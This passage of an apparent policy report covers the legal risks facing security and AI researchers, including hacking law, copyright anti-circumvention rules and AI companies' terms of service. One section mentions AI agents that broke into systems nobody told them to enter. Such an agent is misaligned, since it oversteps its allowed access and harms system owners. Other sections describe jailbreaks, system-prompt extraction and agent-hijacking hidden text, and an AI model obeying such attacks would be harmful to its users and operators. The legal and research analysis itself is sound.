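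Because the research was legal on this reading, Bates dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected it. He also left open whether a website can withdraw a particular user's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter, and whether a tester may use a real company's details to pass an identity check, as Wilson had once done. Courts outside the District of Columbia do not have to follow the ruling, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) pointed out.

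The Supreme Court ruled on the dispute about employees in June 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) describes how Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, used his valid login to look up a number plate for money. Under the act, people exceed their access when they obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" to include any limit on the circumstances in which someone may obtain the information, including a police department's rule against private searches. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a 6–3 majority, read it to refer only to obtaining the information by computer. Van Buren could open the database, so his motive did not matter, but opening a folder that was closed to him could have been a crime.

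Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", but she declined in a footnote to say whether a contract or policy can close a gate, or only technology. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer who forbids staff to open the games folder at all. An employee who opens it to play solitaire might break the law even if the folder has no password. EFF doubts that clever wording could easily turn a company's terms into criminal law. The opinion's next footnote connects the gates to the act's ban on selling passwords, which Lawfare takes as a sign that the court was thinking of identity checks.

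Both rulings help testers who use a product through their own accounts, as most critics of AI products do. They help much less when a tester finds a way into other people's data. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, for example, got into Paradox.ai's staff page with the password "123456", which was weak but still restricted access.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

Testers in that position depend largely on prosecutors' restraint. In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed its prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research.

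The Department of Justice's policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The tester must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to make that kind of product, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before charging anyone under the CFAA, and must inform the deputy attorney general if they want to bring charges against the specialists' advice.

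The policy also rules out charges for merely breaking a public website's terms, such as by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites. Federal prosecutors nationwide thus follow a rule close to the one in *Sandvig*.

But the policy binds only federal prosecutors. States have their own hacking laws, and companies can still sue under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes. The policy expressly gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court. It was still in the department's manual in May 2026, but a future attorney general could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

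The definition of good-faith research is also limited to security. A researcher who uses fake accounts to test a hiring chatbot for bias can rely on the rule about terms of service, but not on the rule about research. A clear cease-and-desist letter from the company may therefore be enough to stop the study, because the department then regards the researcher as unauthorised and its direction not to prosecute security research does not apply.

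### The student, the app and the Supreme Court

West Virginia let some overseas and military voters use the voting app Voatz in the 2018 general election, and 144 of them did. That October, the Boston company that makes the app blocked an attempt to get into its live system.

After someone tried to hack West Virginia's mobile voting app in 2018, state officials referred the attempt to the FBI as a "deterrent", according to StateScoop's *Hacking attempt reported against West Virginia’s mobile voting app*. A year later, Collier reported in *FBI investigating if attempted 2018 voting app hack was linked to Michigan* that the attempt had apparently come from a University of Michigan course on election security, which had told students not to meddle with existing election systems. The FBI had obtained a warrant to search one student's phone, but prosecutors had not charged anyone. The US attorney,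 Mike Stuart, warned against such attempts even "in the name of an academic exercise", according to *Mobile voting system used in Utah County*.

Voatz gave West Virginia information about a researcher, and the state referred the matter to the FBI. Voatz's chief executive, Nimit Sawhney, told CNN, "We stopped them, caught them and reported them to the authorities." The company's *Behind the Scenes* (2021) later complained that the media had wrongly accused Voatz of reporting the researcher to the FBI, since the state had made the referral.

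Voatz also ran a bug bounty, which promised to treat testing within its rules as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Sawhney said the live election system was outside those rules. But according to *Response to Voatz’s Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2020), an open letter by security experts, the company changed its promise after the news broke so that it no longer covered what the student had done. In March 2020 HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, removed Voatz for failing to act in good faith towards researchers, the first time it had removed a company.

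The FBI investigation was already public when three MIT researchers, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, examined the app. Their paper, *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, explains that they stayed away from the company's servers because testing a running election system would have raised unacceptable legal and ethical problems. They took apart the Android app and connected it to an imitation server they had built. They found that someone who controlled a voter's phone could change the vote, and someone watching the network could sometimes learn it. They reported this through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, with help from a university law clinic, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers identify security vulnerabilities in voting app*.

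Voatz accused the researchers who tested its app of faulty analysis and "bad faith recommendations", as MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can change votes in an online election app* (2020) reported. It objected, among other things, that the app they tested had never connected to its servers. The researchers had avoided those servers partly for legal reasons, so Voatz was criticizing a weakness in their evidence that the law had helped create. Trail of Bits, a security firm hired by Voatz, later confirmed the findings. West Virginia chose another supplier for its 2020 primary.

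In September 2020 Voatz filed a brief in *Van Buren* supporting a broad reading of the CFAA. It said the MIT team had worked "on an unauthorized basis" and that publishing theoretical flaws could do harm. Voatz argued that during a live election it should not have to work out which attackers mean well.

The security researcher Jack Cable organised the experts' letter in reply, and more than 70 people and organisations signed it, according to Stanford CIS (2020). They said the MIT team needed no permission, because it had never touched Voatz's computers. They also argued that a company's promise not to sue gives limited protection. It does not bind the company's suppliers, whose systems a tester may also reach, and a tester who broke any of the bounty's rules could be committing a crime on a broad reading of the CFAA.

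Voatz had a reasonable case about the student. Officials cannot easily tell a student from a spy during an election, and even the Justice Department's later policy protects only testing designed to avoid harm. But this argument does not apply to the MIT team, whose work could not have disrupted an election. By treating the two alike, the company supported its critics' claim that a system's maker should not decide which research is legal.

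### Germany's hacking law

Section 202a of Germany's criminal code punishes anyone who, without permission, overcomes a security measure to reach data meant for someone else. The maximum sentence is three years, and good intentions are no defence. Section 202b covers interception, and section 202c, which the Chaos Computer Club opposes, covers hacker tools.

In May 2021 the software developer Lilith Wittmann found that an app the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) used for door-to-door campaigning exposed personal data about some 18,500 campaign workers. She told the party, the federal cybersecurity agency (BSI) and Berlin's data protection authority. The party took the app offline and filed a criminal complaint. When Wittmann revealed in August that the police were investigating her, the CDU apologised and said it had withdrawn the complaint. Prosecutors closed the case in September because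 the data had been openly accessible, so she had not overcome any security measure.

In 2021 a freelance programmer was investigating a fault for a customer of Modern Solution, a firm that connected shops to online marketplaces. He found the password to the firm's database in readable form inside its software, logged in, and saw records on about 700,000 shoppers. He told the company, and a blogger published the story. The police searched his home that September. A court in Jülich at first refused to try him because, it said, the data was not properly secured, but a higher court disagreed. In January 2024 the Jülich court fined him €3,000, and he lost his appeals.

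The CDU and Modern Solution were both careless with other people's data, and both testers reported what they found. Wittmann was legally safe only because the CDU's app had no protection at all. The law treated the Modern Solution tester differently because that company had a password, however badly it was hidden.

The justice ministry's 2024 draft would have changed this. Access would no longer have been unauthorised if the tester was looking for a security hole, needed the access to do so, and intended to tell the operator, the maker or the BSI. The draft might not have protected the programmer, who would have had to show that he logged in to find a security hole rather than the cause of his customer's fault. The governing coalition collapsed within days of the draft's publication, and the bill went no further. In 2025 the next coalition promised legal certainty for security researchers,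 but the Gesellschaft für Informatik was still complaining about the law in August 2026.

Another German bill could make testers warier of reporting flaws to the state. In July 2026 the interior ministry proposed that the BSI pass software vulnerabilities, including unpatched ones, to the foreign intelligence service, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), Disclose.io's weekly bulletin. A tester who reported a flaw to the BSI to get it fixed might then help the intelligence service exploit it.

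### Protection in other European countries

Belgium and Portugal have written protection for uninvited testers into law, and Latvia has proposed to.

| | Limits on the test | Whom the tester must tell | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, since 2023 | Necessary and proportionate steps only, with no intent to defraud or harm | The organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, within 24 hours under a 2024 law | No publication without the centre's consent |
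| Portugal, law passed in 2025 | Necessary steps only, without phishing, malware or disruption, and for no gain beyond normal pay | The system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, immediately | Delete any data within ten days of the fix |
| Latvia, 2026 draft | Necessary steps only, without overburdening or endangering the system | The organisation or the national authority | Do not exploit the flaw to see how much damage it could do |

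These laws answer Morgan Reed's objection that a company cannot tell a tester from a criminal, because they require a well-meaning tester to come forward quickly. But the Belgian law also limits testing as a check on government, because a state agency can stop a tester from publishing a flaw even when it is in the state's own software. Under that law, the Chaos Computer Club would have needed official consent to publish its analysis of the police trojan.

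Latvia's draft would require an organisation that receives a report of a flaw to fix it and tell the national authority. L0pht's client in the 1990s had no such duty and left its network open. According to the ministry's explanatory note, companies could not use restrictive programme rules to narrow testers' rights. But the draft covers only essential and important service providers and critical infrastructure.

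*Policy Pulse* objects that the Latvian draft bases testers' protection on what happens to the system rather than on what they intended, so a careful tester could lose protection because a fragile server crashed. This is a serious defect, although a server crash can harm a hospital whatever the tester intended. The bulletin suggests adding intent to the conditions for protection and letting testers rebut the presumption that they are to blame for any damage.

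The draft also leaves Latvia's criminal code unchanged. The explanatory note says permitted testing would not count as illegal access, but such a note does not bind prosecutors or courts. In June 2026, a month before the consultation opened, police began criminal proceedings against the security expert Elvis Strazdiņš after he publicly analysed a data breach at the state forestry company.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no public-interest defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would create a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities and observe certain safeguards. How much this helps researchers will depend on those safeguards, especially whether they let people without professional qualifications use the defence.

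The measures in all four countries deal with security vulnerabilities. None is designed to protect people who study bias or false output, although they seldom need to get past any security.

### How far the law deters testers

Surveys suggest that many testers worry about the law. A working group convened by a US Commerce Department agency surveyed 414 security researchers in 2015 and 2016, and 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a maker to disclose a flaw. In a 2020 British survey by the trade association techUK and the CyberUp Campaign, 80% of security professionals said they worried about breaking the law when researching vulnerabilities or investigating attackers. CyberUp was campaigning to change the Computer Misuse Act, and people worried about the act were probably more likely to answer.

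The American figure also doesn't mean that 60% of researchers had given up testing. A researcher who is afraid of a company might still test its product and publish anonymously, or tell nobody. Those who have stopped testing may no longer think of themselves as researchers, so a survey would miss them.

Testimony in *Sandvig* shows that researchers' behaviour may not reveal how much they fear prosecution. The government argued that the two professors were not really afraid of it and had already done similar research, but one of them, Mislove, testified that the risk to his students weighed heavily on him. Both can be true, since a professor may accept a risk for himself that he would not impose on a student. A senior Justice Department official testified that he did not expect a prosecution in such a case but could not rule one out.

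Testers' actions are better evidence of the effects of legal risk than their stated fears. After the CDU's complaint against Wittmann, the Chaos Computer Club announced that it would stop reporting flaws to the party. The MIT team changed its method. These cases show that legal risk affects how people test and whom they tell, but they do not show how many flaws go unfound as a result. Researchers could get a better measure by comparing the number and quality of reports in Belgium before and after its 2023 change in the law with those in a neighbouring country that kept its old law. Even then, a rise might partly reflect publicity about the change.

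### AI agents and the meaning of "authorized"

In 2026 American lawyers began to ask whether the CFAA was too narrow. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's incidents would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Hacking law in general assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*

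Leonard Bailey, who helped develop the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA, as it stands, for these cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thought only the first company could plead ignorance, because the others had seen what such agents could do. His argument is stronger against a company whose own agents have broken in somewhere before, but knowing that an agent might break in is still different from knowing that it is doing so.

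On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. *Policy Pulse* reports that the judges treated the agent as a tool, so under the CFAA the user, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's site. On that reasoning, testers are responsible for where they send their agents, and Jonas Wiedermann-Möller would count as the visitor to every website his agent searched for traces of OpenAI's agent.

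A tester whose agent goes further than instructed could make the same defence as OpenAI, that nobody intended the break-in. If Congress removed the need to prove knowledge so that prosecutors could charge AI companies, it would weaken that defence for testers too. McKinney and Python blame the companies' incidents on failing to take basic precautions. A separate duty on AI developers to contain their models would address that carelessness without criminalising more kinds of access.

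On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum that lets approved private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The following week's *Policy Pulse* (2026) explains that two officials must approve each operation and that a company must put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the rules. The memorandum requires compliance with the CFAA but does not change the act or mention good-faith research. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded that the memorandum appeared to offer no protection from civil lawsuits.

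The officials had 60 days, until about 11 October, to publish procedures. *Policy Pulse* expects courts to cite the procedures' language on "authorized" access. In *Sandvig* and *Van Buren*, authorisation came from whoever controlled the computer. Under the memorandum, it comes from the government, against the wishes of the people whose computers a company enters. Courts need not extend that idea to other cases, and doing so would not help an ordinary tester, because only approved companies can get the government's permission.

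## Anti-circumvention law and AI research

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) can make it illegal for testers to get past a digital lock on software, even on a device they own. Congress passed the law in October 1998, five months after L0pht's hackers complained to senators that they could not legally take Windows apart. It was meant to stop people from pirating music, films and software, but the locks it protects also keep out testers.

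### How section 1201 works

Section 1201 applies only when a technical measure controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the software in a voting machine. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the legal test for such a measure. In normal operation, the measure must require people to supply information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password or an encryption key passes this test. A person breaks the law by decrypting the work, or by bypassing, removing or disabling the measure, without the owner's authority.

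The ban applies even if the person's later use of the work would not infringe copyright, as the trade publication DOTmed points out. Someone who decrypts a voting machine's software to look for flaws may be liable for the decryption, even if copyright law allows them to study the code. Copyright owners can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act. Wilful violation for profit is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

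Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into the law, including one for security testing. That exception requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, so it does not help people who test someone else's system uninvited.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that their use probably does not infringe copyright. They must also show that section 1201 itself, rather than a contract or a company's business decision, is more likely than not to hinder that use over the next three years. Inconvenience or a few isolated cases are not enough. The Librarian granted two exemptions in 2000 and more than two dozen in 2024.

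An exemption does not override contracts or other laws such as the CFAA. It also does not cover section 1201's separate ban on supplying tools for bypassing locks, which the Librarian of Congress has no power to lift, according to the 2021 rule reproduced by Justia (2021). A tester may therefore be allowed to break a lock but not to give other testers a program that breaks it.

### Threats against researchers

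The first well-known threat against researchers followed a challenge issued in September 2000 by the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record and technology companies. The initiative offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could defeat its methods of marking music files against copying. Edward Felten, whose group later studied Diebold's machines, worked on the challenge with colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. They reported defeating all four of the initiative's digital watermarks, but gave up any claim to the prize because it came with a confidentiality agreement.

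The team planned to present its paper at a conference in Pittsburgh in April 2001. That month Matthew Oppenheim, an executive at the Recording Industry Association of America, wrote to Felten that publication could expose the researchers to legal action under the DMCA. The researchers withdrew the paper. The association later said it had never meant to sue. The researchers asked a court to declare that they could publish, and they presented the paper in August without being sued. In November the judge dismissed their case, so they never got a ruling on whether the threat had any legal basis.

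In 2005 Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs left customers' computers open to attack. Millions of people had bought the CDs, but Halderman delayed publishing for several weeks to consult lawyers about the DMCA. In the meantime, another researcher revealed the problem. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for research on CDs with such flaws.

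Diebold used a different part of the DMCA against its critics. In 2003 students at Swarthmore College posted thousands of leaked company emails, some of which discussed faults in its voting machines. Diebold sent the college and several internet providers copyright notices under section 512, which protects hosts from liability for their users' infringements if they promptly remove the material. The college took the emails down. Two students and a small internet provider sued, and Diebold paid $125,000 after a federal judge ruled in 2004 that it had knowingly misrepresented its rights. The judge found that no reasonable copyright owner could have thought copyright protected the emails about technical problems.

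The students had copied documents but had not bypassed a lock, so section 1201 was not at issue. A company can use a section 512 notice to silence a critic quickly, because the host usually removes the material before a judge reviews it. But section 512 also lets victims of a knowingly false notice claim damages, as the students did. Section 1201 has no such penalty for baseless legal threats.

### The exemption for security research

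In 2015 the Librarian of Congress adopted a broader exemption for good-faith security research. It covered consumer devices (expressly including voting machines), cars and certain medical devices. Researchers had to wait a year before using it on most products but could start on voting machines immediately, in time for the 2016 presidential election. People who attacked second-hand voting machines at DEF CON's Voting Village in 2017 could rely on the exemption.

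At first, the exemption required testers to acquire the device lawfully, work in a controlled setting and obey every other applicable law, so violating the CFAA could also remove their protection under section 1201. In 2018 the Librarian extended the exemption to software on any lawfully acquired device, and to other people's systems if the owner or operator agreed. The Librarian also dropped the requirement of a controlled setting, although testers still had to work in a way designed to avoid harm. In 2021 the Librarian dropped the condition about other laws, so a tester who breaks one is still liable under it but no longer loses the exemption.

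Section 1201 did not prevent the most important early work on voting machines, and Diebold did not sue over the Johns Hopkins or Princeton study. The law may still have discouraged researchers with less support from a university or its lawyers.

The exemption covers only security flaws. A researcher who bypasses a digital lock to test whether a product discriminates or gives false answers has to argue that these problems are security flaws.

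### The AI petition

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for an exemption to cover research into bias in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) notes that his proposal also covered sharing the findings and the techniques for exposing bias. Weiss filed no evidence in the first round of comments and did not attend the hearing; others made most of the case for the exemption.

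The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and the company OpenPolicy asked for a broader exemption than Weiss had, covering all "trustworthiness" research, including work on discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement by AI systems. A group of academics including Shayne Longpre supported them. The supporters identified three barriers that testers must get past: accounts that a company can close, limits on how many requests a user can send, and safeguards that block unwanted questions or answers. They argued that bypassing these barriers was fair use because researchers copy little or none of the software and publish findings about it rather than a rival product.

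The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, went further and endorsed an exemption.

ACT, the app makers' association, opposed the petition, as did groups representing the film, music and video-game industries and two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The disc licensors feared that an exemption for AI could expose the locks on films, as did Steven Englund at the hearing. ACT thought policymakers should settle questions about such a new technology elsewhere. Several opponents also argued that the supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service.

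To win an exemption, the researchers had to argue that their ordinary methods might be illegal. The copyright owners, who usually want section 1201 to apply as broadly as possible, argued that it did not cover these methods. The disc licensors wrote that bypassing an AI system's safety guardrails gave a user no more access to the copyrighted work.

### Why the Register refused

In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the petition, and the Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). She did not dispute the value of the research and found that it probably did not infringe copyright. She recommended refusal because, on the evidence she had, section 1201 was not what was hindering the researchers.

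She first narrowed the request to generative AI that companies run on their own servers. The supporters had given no examples of section 1201 hindering research on phones, televisions or other devices, and they had not shown any difficulty with models that people can download. Longpre and his colleagues had written that outsiders often test Meta's models because a researcher using a downloaded copy has no account that can be closed.

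Perlmutter then considered each of the three barriers. She wrote that a login system is a classic example of an access control, so someone who hacked one could violate section 1201. But the researchers had described opening a new account after a ban or using a colleague's account. Most federal district courts have held that entering a valid password does not circumvent an access control, even if the person has no permission to use the password.

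Limits on requests do not meet the legal test for an access control, because they restrict how many requests users send and do not require users to supply anything. Some researchers dealt with the limits by spacing out their requests, a method OpenAI's documentation explains. The Register of Copyrights considered this compliance with the limit. Other researchers switched between internet addresses, which she thought was probably not circumvention either, though she called the evidence on this practice thin.

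Companies' safeguards include filtering questions and answers, giving the model hidden instructions, and training it to avoid harmful output. None of these measures requires the user to supply a key, and a practically endless variety of questions gets through. The Register reasoned that a jailbreak is another question, which the system appears to process like any other. It defeats the safeguard's purpose without disabling the safeguard. Some jailbreaks resemble lock-picking more than others, but she doubted that any of those described to her would count as circumvention.

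NTIA agreed with her about accounts and limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. In its view, a tester who tricks a model into revealing hidden instructions that it was trained not to disclose has bypassed an access control. Kevin Liu did this to Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, so the two agencies would apparently disagree about whether section 1201 covered his test, which is one of the best known of any AI product.

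NTIA and the Register also disagreed about how much evidence was needed to show that section 1201 deterred researchers. NTIA accepted researchers' general statements that it did. The Register said that researchers did not necessarily need to produce a threatening letter, but that without a single concrete example she could not conclude that the law was stopping anyone. One study had left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main tests because repeated jailbreak attempts got accounts suspended. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts and finished his project. Both cases showed that bans obstruct research, but neither researcher had mentioned section 1201.

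Her demand for an example was reasonable because she also doubted the law applied. Halderman's delay in disclosing the flaw in Sony's CDs is the kind of evidence that would have helped. The flaw and the delay were both known, and people were at risk in the meantime. But deterred researchers rarely leave such evidence.

The Register also cautioned that granting an exemption researchers did not need might lead companies to infer that any AI research outside its terms was illegal.

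### What the refusal leaves open

The refusal of an exemption still helps people who test chatbots through ordinary accounts, because the Copyright Office's opinion is that they probably do not need one. A company that sues one of them under section 1201 will have to explain why the Office was wrong. But the Register's view does not bind a court, and she limited it to the conduct described to her, so testers lack the firm defence that an exemption would have given them.

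Someone who breaks into an AI company's servers to copy a model has no such assurance. The Register did not decide whether copyright protects the models themselves, but she thought it probably protected at least some of the programs around them.

The refusal also offers little help to people who test AI on devices they own. A researcher might decrypt the software in a doorbell camera to find out whether it recognises darker-skinned visitors less reliably. Section 1201 forbids such decryption, so the Register's reasoning about chatbots does not apply. The security-research exemption may not cover this work. NTIA asked the Register to say that the exemption covered at least some research of this kind, but she declined, partly because nobody had formally requested an expansion. This gap matters more as manufacturers put AI into cars, phones and household products.

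Better evidence might not be enough to get an exemption for testing on companies' own servers. The Register said she would have "significant reservations" about authorising people to bypass controls on machines they had no legal right to use. She mentioned the risk of abuse and the cost of computing, which an AI company pays whenever a tester sends it a question.

Recent lawsuits over web scraping, the automated copying of websites, have raised a related question about what counts as an access control. Google sued SerpApi, which collects and resells Google's search results, for getting past Google's anti-scraping system. A federal judge in California dismissed the claim in July 2026. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, Google had not plausibly alleged that the system operated with the authority of the owners of the copyright in the results. Southern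 (2026), in *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, took the ruling to mean that blocking scrapers from public pages does not by itself create a claim under section 1201. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Google tried again and lost in November, when the court gave it 21 days to amend its complaint.

The reasoning in Google's case should reassure volunteers who search public websites for traces of AI agents. It is less reassuring for people who test AI products, because the maker usually owns the copyright in its software and can authorise the locks on it.

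Reddit has brought a similar suit against SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity. In *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, Masnick (2026) objects that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi took the posts from Google's search results. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, written for EFF, Stoltz (2026) argues that the suit threatens researchers and journalists who need automated tools to study what people publish online.

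### The 2027 cycle

The U.S. Copyright Office began its next review in June 2026, and its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) set a deadline of 24 August for petitions. To renew an existing exemption, a petitioner only has to explain in a paragraph or two why people still need it and declare that nothing important has changed. The Office then recommends renewal unless an opponent produces evidence that the earlier findings are no longer reliable. Michael Weinberg, for example, asked in August to renew the exemption for 3D printers. Nobody objected, and by late October he had announced success in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026).

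However, renewal cannot change an exemption's wording, so anyone who wanted the security-research exemption to cover bias research had to file a separate petition and prove the case from the beginning.

On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and planned to renew every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. It plans to renew the security-research exemption, as Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

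The Office also received 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions. It sorted these and the disputed one on medical devices into ten classes. Gayed lists six of the ten: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, two on video games and a broad one on repair. None of the six concerns AI research.

In the renewals, the Office confirmed that nonprofit academic researchers may bypass locks, such as those on e-books, to compile training data for AI models, within the limits of the existing exemptions for analysing large collections of texts and films. No express exemption covers an academic who breaks the lock on a household device to test its model for bias.

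Supporters of the ten proposed classes have until 7 December 2026 to submit their evidence and legal arguments. Opponents must answer by 22 February 2027, and supporters can reply until 22 March. Hearings follow in the spring. Researchers who want an exemption for AI testing but did not petition by August will probably have to wait for the cycle that ends in 2030, unless Congress acts first. The Register suggested in 2024 that Congress might wish to act.

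## Terms of service and account bans

Both sides in the dispute over the AI exemption agreed that companies' terms of service stood in researchers' way.

A company whose model runs only on its own servers can end a study by closing the researcher's account. It does not have to go to court, prove that the researcher broke a rule, or give a reason. Breaking a website's terms is probably not a crime in the United States, but that doesn't restore a closed account. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers depend on these accounts for their other work, so a ban over one risky test can disrupt far more than that study.

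Companies have less control over a model that people can download. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's right to the model if its output became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. But Meta could not switch off downloaded copies, so it would have had to go to court to enforce that term.

### The 2024 survey

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most prohibited tests for the most sensitive flaws, such as trying to get a model to produce hate speech, but Cohere allowed adversarial tests if the tester immediately reported any output that broke its rules.

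| Protection | Companies that offered it |
|---|---|
| Promise of legal protection for security research | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| Similar promise for other safety research | OpenAI, in part |
| Detailed account of how the company enforces its rules | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Some explanation when it blocks a request | Google, Inflection |
| A way to appeal | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney |

No company protected all good-faith research. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so their promises of protection were least useful in a dispute with the company. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety in January 2024, after reading a draft of the survey, but what this covered remained unclear.

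Published policies were a poor guide to how companies treated testers. Midjourney had an appeals process but suspended researchers more often than any other company the team knew of. OpenAI's rules were strict, but it often enforced them loosely.

Stanford HAI repeated in a February 2025 brief that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the same survey. It also noted that many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

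### Current terms

The survey covered long-outdated models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the companies have since changed some of their rules. OpenAI's June 2025 agreement with business customers forbids them to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Jailbreaking a model bypasses these protections, so testing for jailbreaks breaks the agreement unless OpenAI has allowed it. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the company looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and may suspend or close accounts.

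In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws. It covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways to evade the company's account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. A researcher who showed that ChatGPT gave worse answers to one group of people could be rewarded only under this case-by-case provision.

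Since May 2024, Google's terms have prohibited jailbreaking outside the company's own testing programmes. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibited it without the company's prior authorisation. The companies invite some testing of their models' safeguards, but their terms don't give uninvited testers general permission.

### Documented bans

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot count these bans or judge whether any were justified.

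The best-documented case is that of Reid Southen, a film artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced film stills. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the results in January 2024. Midjourney had repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so suspensions could soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts. Southen co-wrote the survey, so its account of his case is not independent. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over similar copying in June 2025.

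Tim Boucher, in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, describes losing his account with an unnamed image generator. He had found that it would produce nude images of people without their consent, against the company's rules. The company had no bounty, no disclosure programme and no private way to report the problem, so he published his findings. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote about it. The company then suspended Boucher without explanation or a chance to appeal. A second journalist found that the flaw was still there.

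Boucher stopped testing because he feared that opening a second account would violate section 1201. The Register of Copyrights later concluded that it probably would not, but the company could have closed the second account too.

In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others involved in New York University's Ad Observatory. The project's volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, so that researchers could study how advertisers chose their audiences. Edelson said the closures also cut off more than two dozen researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through her team.

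Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and that the company had acted in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Two days after the ban, a senior official at the commission wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research.

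### Threats and lawsuits

Facebook had threatened Ad Observatory before the ban. In a letter sent in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, the company demanded that the team stop collecting data and delete what it had.

There is less published evidence of threats against people who test AI products than of bans. In its December 2023 terms, Midjourney told anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A tester who deliberately requested a film still to see whether the model would copy it might count as an infringer.

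Lawsuits are rarer still. Longpre and colleagues cite only one court case about generative AI as an example of this risk, and the AI company did not start it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI argued in its defence that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

In July 2023, X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the site. X said the group had broken its terms by collecting posts automatically and had used another organisation's login to access a data service. X claimed it had lost tens of millions of dollars because advertisers left.

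Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X's claimed losses came from advertisers' reactions to what the group had published, and Breyer noted that X was not seeking compensation for harm to its computers. X said it would appeal.

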